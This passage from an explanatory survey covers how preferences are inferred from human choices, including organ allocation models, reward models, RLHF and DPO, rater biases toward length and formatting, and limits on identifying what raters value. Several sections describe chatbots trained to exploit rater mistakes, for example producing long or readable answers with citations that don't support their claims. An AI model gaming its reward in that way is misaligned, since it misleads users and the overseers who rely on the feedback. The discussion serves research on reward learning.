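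Hüyük and colleagues compared LORI with a single learned score on simulated decisions about cancer treatment. The simulated experts prioritised keeping the patient's white blood cell count high enough over shrinking the tumour. LORI predicted 92.4% of new preferences and the single score 89.1%. As with DM1 to DM4, the researchers generated the choices with the kind of rule LORI was designed to learn.

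They also applied LORI to real liver transplants in the United States, using about 2.5 million comparisons between the patient who received an organ and others on the waiting list. They described each patient by need, based on expected survival without a transplant, and by benefit, the extra days of life expected from the transplant. In the rule LORI learned, need came first, and no benefit could make up for a difference in need of more than about 65 days. If need and benefit were combined into a single score, a large enough benefit could outweigh any difference in need.

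This agrees with how the system works. It offers livers according to how sick patients are, and doctors may decline an offer to wait for an organ that would benefit their patient more. The learned order can therefore describe the combined result of an official ranking and many doctors' decisions, even if none of them ever ignored a difference of less than 65 days.

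## Reward models trained on human comparisons

Companies that build AI chatbots also collect comparisons, in which a rater picks the better of two answers to the same request. A value model learns to predict these picks, and the company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A wrong score can do more damage here than in the kidney studies, where researchers only compared predictions with choices. Training pushes the chatbot towards whatever the value model scores highly, including features that raters liked only because they were easy to see.

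### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Computer scientists call a value model used in this way a reward model. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the standard version, a neural network that turns a request and an answer into a single score r. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. If the network scores the chosen answer two points higher, the penalty is 0.13. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the penalty is 2.13. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate kidney model to each person, whereas a standard reward model pools the choices of many raters.

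The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting version. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, give the formula for the ideal result, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to

(starting probability) × e^(r/β)

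where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that a long answer and a short one start out equally likely, and that raters prefer the long one 73% of the time, which is a lead of one point. With β = 0.5, the trained model gives the long answer 88% of the time. With β = 0.1, it does so practically every time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this formula to express the score in terms of the language model's own probabilities. It fits the language model to the comparisons without a separate reward model, but keeps the Bradley-Terry assumption.

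Ferrara and colleagues call training on preferences the dominant way of aligning language models, as do Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Keswani and colleagues describe other methods, such as constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and training on worked examples of reasoning. AI models can also do some of the judging. Human raters are therefore one influence among several on a modern chatbot. Ferrara and colleagues ran their experiments on open models with at most eight billion parameters, so their figures show what biased comparisons can do but don't measure the effect on any commercial system.

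### Length, formatting and inconsistent answers

Ferrara and colleagues measured raters' preference for long answers in MultiPref, a public dataset that identifies each rater. After removing ties, they had 30,847 judgments by 227 people. When one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won with log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. Answers with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, had almost the same advantage (0.98). Both figures include some justified preference as well as any bias, because a longer or better organised answer is sometimes more helpful.

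Their correction, BA-DPO, adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(first answer chosen) = σ(r₁ − r₂ + θ(δ₁ − δ₂))

Here δ is 1 if an answer has a given feature, such as being long, and 0 otherwise, and θ is the raters' bias towards that feature. Because θ accounts for some of the long answers' wins, the language model learns less from those wins.

The table gives results for two language models. The gap is the trained model's accuracy in predicting new judgments when the two answers differed in length, minus its accuracy when they did not, in percentage points. A large gap suggests that the model has learned to rely on length as raters do.

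| Training | Tokens per answer, small model | Gap | Tokens per answer, larger model | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting version | 289 | | 310 | |
| DPO | 385 | 12.6 | 378 | 9.5 |
| BA-DPO | 341 | 1.9 | 344 | 3.4 |
| R-DPO | 311 | −4.0 | 317 | −3.8 |

DPO lengthened answers by about a third in the small model and a fifth in the larger one. BA-DPO removed about half of the increase. R-DPO, a length correction published in 2024, removed more, but its negative gap suggests that the model had begun to favour short answers.

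Raters liked formatting as much as length, but DPO hardly changed how often the models formatted their answers. In the small model, the rate rose from 58% to 62%, which is within the variation between training runs. Correcting for one cue can also increase the use of another. When the researchers used R-DPO, which corrects for length, at its published strength, answers shrank to 138 tokens and the formatting rate rose to 70%.

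In MultiPref nobody knows how much of the preference for length is bias, so Ferrara and colleagues also simulated 60 raters with known biases towards the names signed on the answers. DPO raised the chance that an answer was signed with a woman's name from about 50% to 96%. BA-DPO removed between 81% and 95% of such shifts.

A confident tone may also mislead raters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, lists a preference for fluent but wrong answers among the common errors in this kind of data, though it gives no effect size.

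Some choices may not follow any rule. Ghafouri and colleagues cite surveys from the 1960s in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart, apparently because they had no opinion and answered to be cooperative. In two datasets of ratings of AI answers, they found that inconsistency was more than random noise. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13 points on a 100-point scale. They recommend repeating questions, rewording them and reversing the order of the answers. These checks would not catch a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the company meant "emotionally supportive".

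### Which rules do raters use?

None of these studies tested whether raters use take-the-best, tallying or thresholds. The researchers chose the cut-off of 1.5 times as many words to define "long" and did not derive it from anyone's choices. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, says that researchers have rarely applied the psychology of heuristics to judgments of open-ended text.

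The 73% figure fits several rules. Any of these groups could produce it:

- Every rater gives length some weight and balances it against other cues.
- 46% of raters always choose the longer answer, and the rest ignore length.
- Every rater checks accuracy first and uses length only to break ties, which occur in 46% of pairs.

Pairs in which the shorter answer is clearly more accurate would help separate these groups. In the first group, the longer answer would win some of the time, depending on the weights. In the second, it would win at least 46% of the time, with the same people choosing it each time. In the third, it would almost never win.

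The difference matters once training begins. A reward model fitted to the third group gives length a bonus, which does little harm when answers are about as long as those the raters saw. But if the bonus keeps growing with length, a very long and inaccurate answer can score higher than a short and accurate one, although no rater in the group would choose it. The linear model made the same kind of mistake when it compared five dependents with one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that reinforcement learning can produce answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

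BA-DPO estimates a separate θ for each rater, which lets a researcher read part of the rater's behaviour from the model. For the simulated raters, these estimates correlated at 0.95 and 0.98 with the true biases. But the researcher has to name the feature beforehand, just as someone fitting a linear model has to know about "any dependents". A rater's θ is also only a weight, so a researcher can't tell from it whether the rater considers length on every pair or only to break ties.

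### Cycles and pooled raters

Raters' preferences can also form cycles, which no reward model that scores each answer separately can reproduce. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes one proposed solution, Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the scores with a model that compares two answers at a time and treats training as a game. Two players each pick an answer, and the player whose answer raters would prefer wins. The goal is a mix of answers that no other choice beats more than half the time.

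Suppose raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 70% and C to A 60%. The solution is to give A two times in seven, B once and C four times. C is the most common because it beats A, the answer with the most decisive win. Against this mix, each answer wins half the time.

This method gives a sensible policy when cycles exist, but it does not measure how often raters produce them. In the experiments with gambles and budgets, cycles were uncommon unless researchers chose the options to produce them. If the same holds for chatbot answers, a pairwise model may gain little from being able to represent cycles.

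Pooling can hide disagreement even without a cycle. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. If each rater judges one pair, every answer wins half of its comparisons, as it would if everyone guessed. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify different types of rater in general, and that rankings of at least three answers are necessary. If the raters in this example ranked all three answers, the two opposed groups would always put B in the middle, while raters who guessed would do so a third of the time.

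### Values or effort?

A rater may ignore a cue because it doesn't matter to them, or because checking it takes too much work. Suppose two answers about a medicine cite research articles, but only the first answer's articles support its claims. The second answer is easier to read, and two raters choose it without opening the articles. One doesn't care about sources, while the other does but would need twenty minutes to check them. A reward model trained on their choices would learn that sources don't matter, and training against it could then produce readable answers with citations that don't support their claims.

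In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the cost of a cue and observe the effect. When Newell and Shanks stopped charging for information about shares, most of the people who had relied on a single cue began to use others. Datasets of raters' choices usually don't include such a change in cost.

Ferrara and colleagues prove that a version of the problem arises for biases that raters share. Suppose raters choose long answers over short ones 73% of the time. Each row of the table explains this rate equally well.

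| Lead of long answers in quality | Raters' bias towards long answers | Raters choose the long answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 73% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% |
| −1 | 2 | 73% |

The choices do reveal differences between raters. If one rater favours length by one point more than another, enough shared comparisons will show it. But someone has to decide how much of the preference that raters share counts as quality. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was in the starting model, which the paper describes as a normative choice that can't be made from the data.

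Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make the argument general. They divide a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. The two raters' choices fit all of these descriptions:

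| What the rater wants | How the rater chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Well-sourced, readable answers | Skips checks that take too long |
| Readable answers | Always picks what they want |
| Unreadable answers | Always picks the opposite of what they want |
| Nothing in particular | Picks readable answers regardless |

The usual response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any program that specifies a planner and a reward also specifies the behaviour, and a few more lines can turn that behaviour into any of the last three rows. These rows are therefore about as simple as any explanation. The first row is probably more complicated, since it must specify which checks the person skips and how much they would have cared about the results. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this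 last claim informally but do not prove it.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't rule out completely reversed preferences. If a program describes someone who wants good sources and often fails to check them, a slightly longer program describes someone who wants bad sources and fails in exactly the opposite way.

More data about the person's behaviour would not help, because the argument holds even if that behaviour is known perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system needs "normative assumptions" about what counts as a reasonable goal or a mistake. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally.

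*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves a related limit. Suppose two people would leave exactly the same record, but one would want the first answer and the other the second. Any method that uses only the record must treat them alike, so its chances of being right about each add up to at most 100%, and it will be wrong about at least one of them at least half the time, however long the record is. Reliable statements from the person, experiments or justified assumptions can distinguish the two people.

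For the question about the medicine, a company could show raters a summary of what the articles say. Only the rater who cares about sources would then switch to the first answer. This test still assumes that the choice made with the summary is the better guide to what the rater values.

### Errors in the model of the rater

Most methods assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options more often and make more mistakes when options are close in quality. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes a common refinement that gives each rater a separate level of consistency. This can account for a careless rater, but not for a careful one who never opens a link, because that rater chooses consistently while always missing the linked information.

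No model of people will be perfect, and *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies how much a small error in the model affects the reward inferred from a person's actions. In the worst case, the assumed behaviour can be arbitrarily close to the real behaviour, and the squared error in the inferred reward can still be more than half of the largest possible. But the proof changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the dataset, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

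They also proved a more encouraging result. Under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the reward is at most

(2/c) × (error in the model of the person)

where c depends on how strongly behaviour responds to the reward. Halving the error in the model then halves this limit. In one test, ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers inferred the location of the landing pad from a model of how these people played. Their estimate improved as the assumed player became more like the real ones.

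The key assumption, that any change in the reward affects how likely each action is, may fail for people who use heuristics. For example, someone with a difference threshold can value a cue slightly more or less and still make all the same choices.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object that Hong and colleagues measured error by comparing the numbers in the two reward functions. Two functions with tiny numbers can be close together even if they rank every course of action in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues also assumed that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true.

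Skalse and Abate instead measured how differently two reward functions rank possible courses of action. By this measure, reward inference based on the standard models of behaviour is not guaranteed to tolerate even very small errors in those models. In a Bradley-Terry model, for example, score differences of +0.01 and −0.01 predict that people will choose the first option 50.25% and 49.75% of the time, so a tiny mistake about how people choose can reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate found similar problems when a method's assumption about how much a person cares about the future is slightly wrong. A wrong overall noise level does no harm, however, because it rescales the rewards without changing their order.

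These are worst cases, and many of them concern sequences of actions instead of single choices between finished answers. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) reports simulation results that fall between the two positions. Wrongly assuming noisy rationality made the inferred rewards much worse, but knowing the type of bias was often enough to infer rewards well, even when the assumed strength of the bias was wrong. A researcher who knew that raters skip checks that take effort might therefore infer their preferences well without knowing exactly when they skip them.

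Another difficulty is that people may still be learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) proves that a person who learns to pick the best option does not necessarily reveal how they rank the others. Guarantees are possible if the person is noisily rational throughout, but according to the paper itself, this model doesn't account for the limits of human reasoning.

### Copy, predict or correct?

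Researchers also disagree about whether a model of a person should follow the person's own decision rule, predict their choices by any means, or work out what they would choose if they had more time.

The best argument for following the person's rule is that people may refuse to hand over important decisions to a system that reasons in an unfamiliar way. Keswani and colleagues argue this in an ICML 2026 position paper. They want AI systems to reason as their users would "given sufficient time and information", rather than copy hurried shortcuts. They cite research on military medics, who would hand over decisions to a colleague with a somewhat different tolerance for risk. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to rely on a colleague who favoured their own group.

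Keswani and colleagues also surveyed 150 Americans about three equally accurate kinds of AI. The first reasoned like a person, the second reasoned in an unfamiliar way that it could explain, and the third could not explain its reasoning. Of the respondents, 86.6% said they could imagine a situation in which they would prefer the first kind, but a clear majority preferred it in only five of 16 areas, including moral advice, medical allocation and bail. Respondents tended to prefer machine reasoning for fixing software and spotting card fraud.

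The survey's wording probably favored the human-like system, because it compared that system to a "thoughtful, informed person" and described the machine's reasoning as possibly "foreign". For kidneys and self-driving cars, participants were asked how much it mattered that the system's reasoning was similar to their own. Over a quarter called this essential and another quarter called it very desirable, but more people considered accuracy essential.

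In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reasons given for advice separately from the decisions it recommended. They measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For someone who puts family first, one adviser might recommend the promotion because the money would help the family. Another might recommend the family time because it leaves the person free for a better offer later. A third would give both the expected decision and the matching reason.

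When choosing whom to ask, participants picked the adviser who shared only their reasons 40% of the time, compared with about 30% for each of the others. This preference weakened when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. The share who wanted no adviser rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting the AI act for them. So people care about reasons, but agreement on reasons is not enough for them to delegate. The study inferred each participant's expected decision from a questionnaire about values, so some may have favoured the "opposing" decision. It also tested only the reasons advisers gave, not how they reached their decisions.

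The case for prediction is that a system only needs to reliably make the choices a person would make. Keswani and colleagues quote an opponent who says trust should depend on "objective performance". Choices are also much easier to collect than explanations, and a predictive model doesn't need an outsider to decide which choices were mistakes. In the kidney data, logistic regression predicted people's choices about as well as the model built to represent their rules.

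This argument is strongest when new cases resemble the old ones. It is weaker for a reward model, because training the language model changes the answers that the reward model scores. A reward model that predicts raters perfectly will also predict their mistakes, and the language model will learn to exploit them.

That is the main reason to correct raters instead. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, argue that people use shortcuts because they have little time, and that a language model need not inherit them. In their method, another language model estimates the probability D that a rater's choice reflects a known bias. The comparison then gets a consistency setting of

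1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − D)))

where t is a threshold and k determines how sharply the setting falls as D rises. With t = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice with a 20% chance of bias gets a setting of 0.95, and one with an 80% chance gets 0.05. The second choice then has almost no effect on the reward model.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases, such as judging a woman more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. They simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four, and report that their method made the trained model choose the unbiased answer more often. But these questions have right answers, which the researchers also used to tune the method. For a question of taste or morality, the method depends on the standard for mistakes built into the language model used to detect bias, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong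 and Mindermann described.

Shortcuts can also be accurate. Take-the-best judged new cities about as well as regression, so a method that discounted every choice based on one cue could discard good judgments. More time can also change what people want, as it did for some of the people interviewed about kidneys.

Keswani and colleagues suggest involving the person when the aims conflict. They imagine a hiring manager who claims to value applicants from a range of colleges but keeps choosing graduates of elite universities. A model that copied the manager's choices would favour elite universities, while one that followed the stated rule would not. The system could show the manager this conflict and let them choose whether to change the model or their own decisions. There is little evidence yet on how best to do this.
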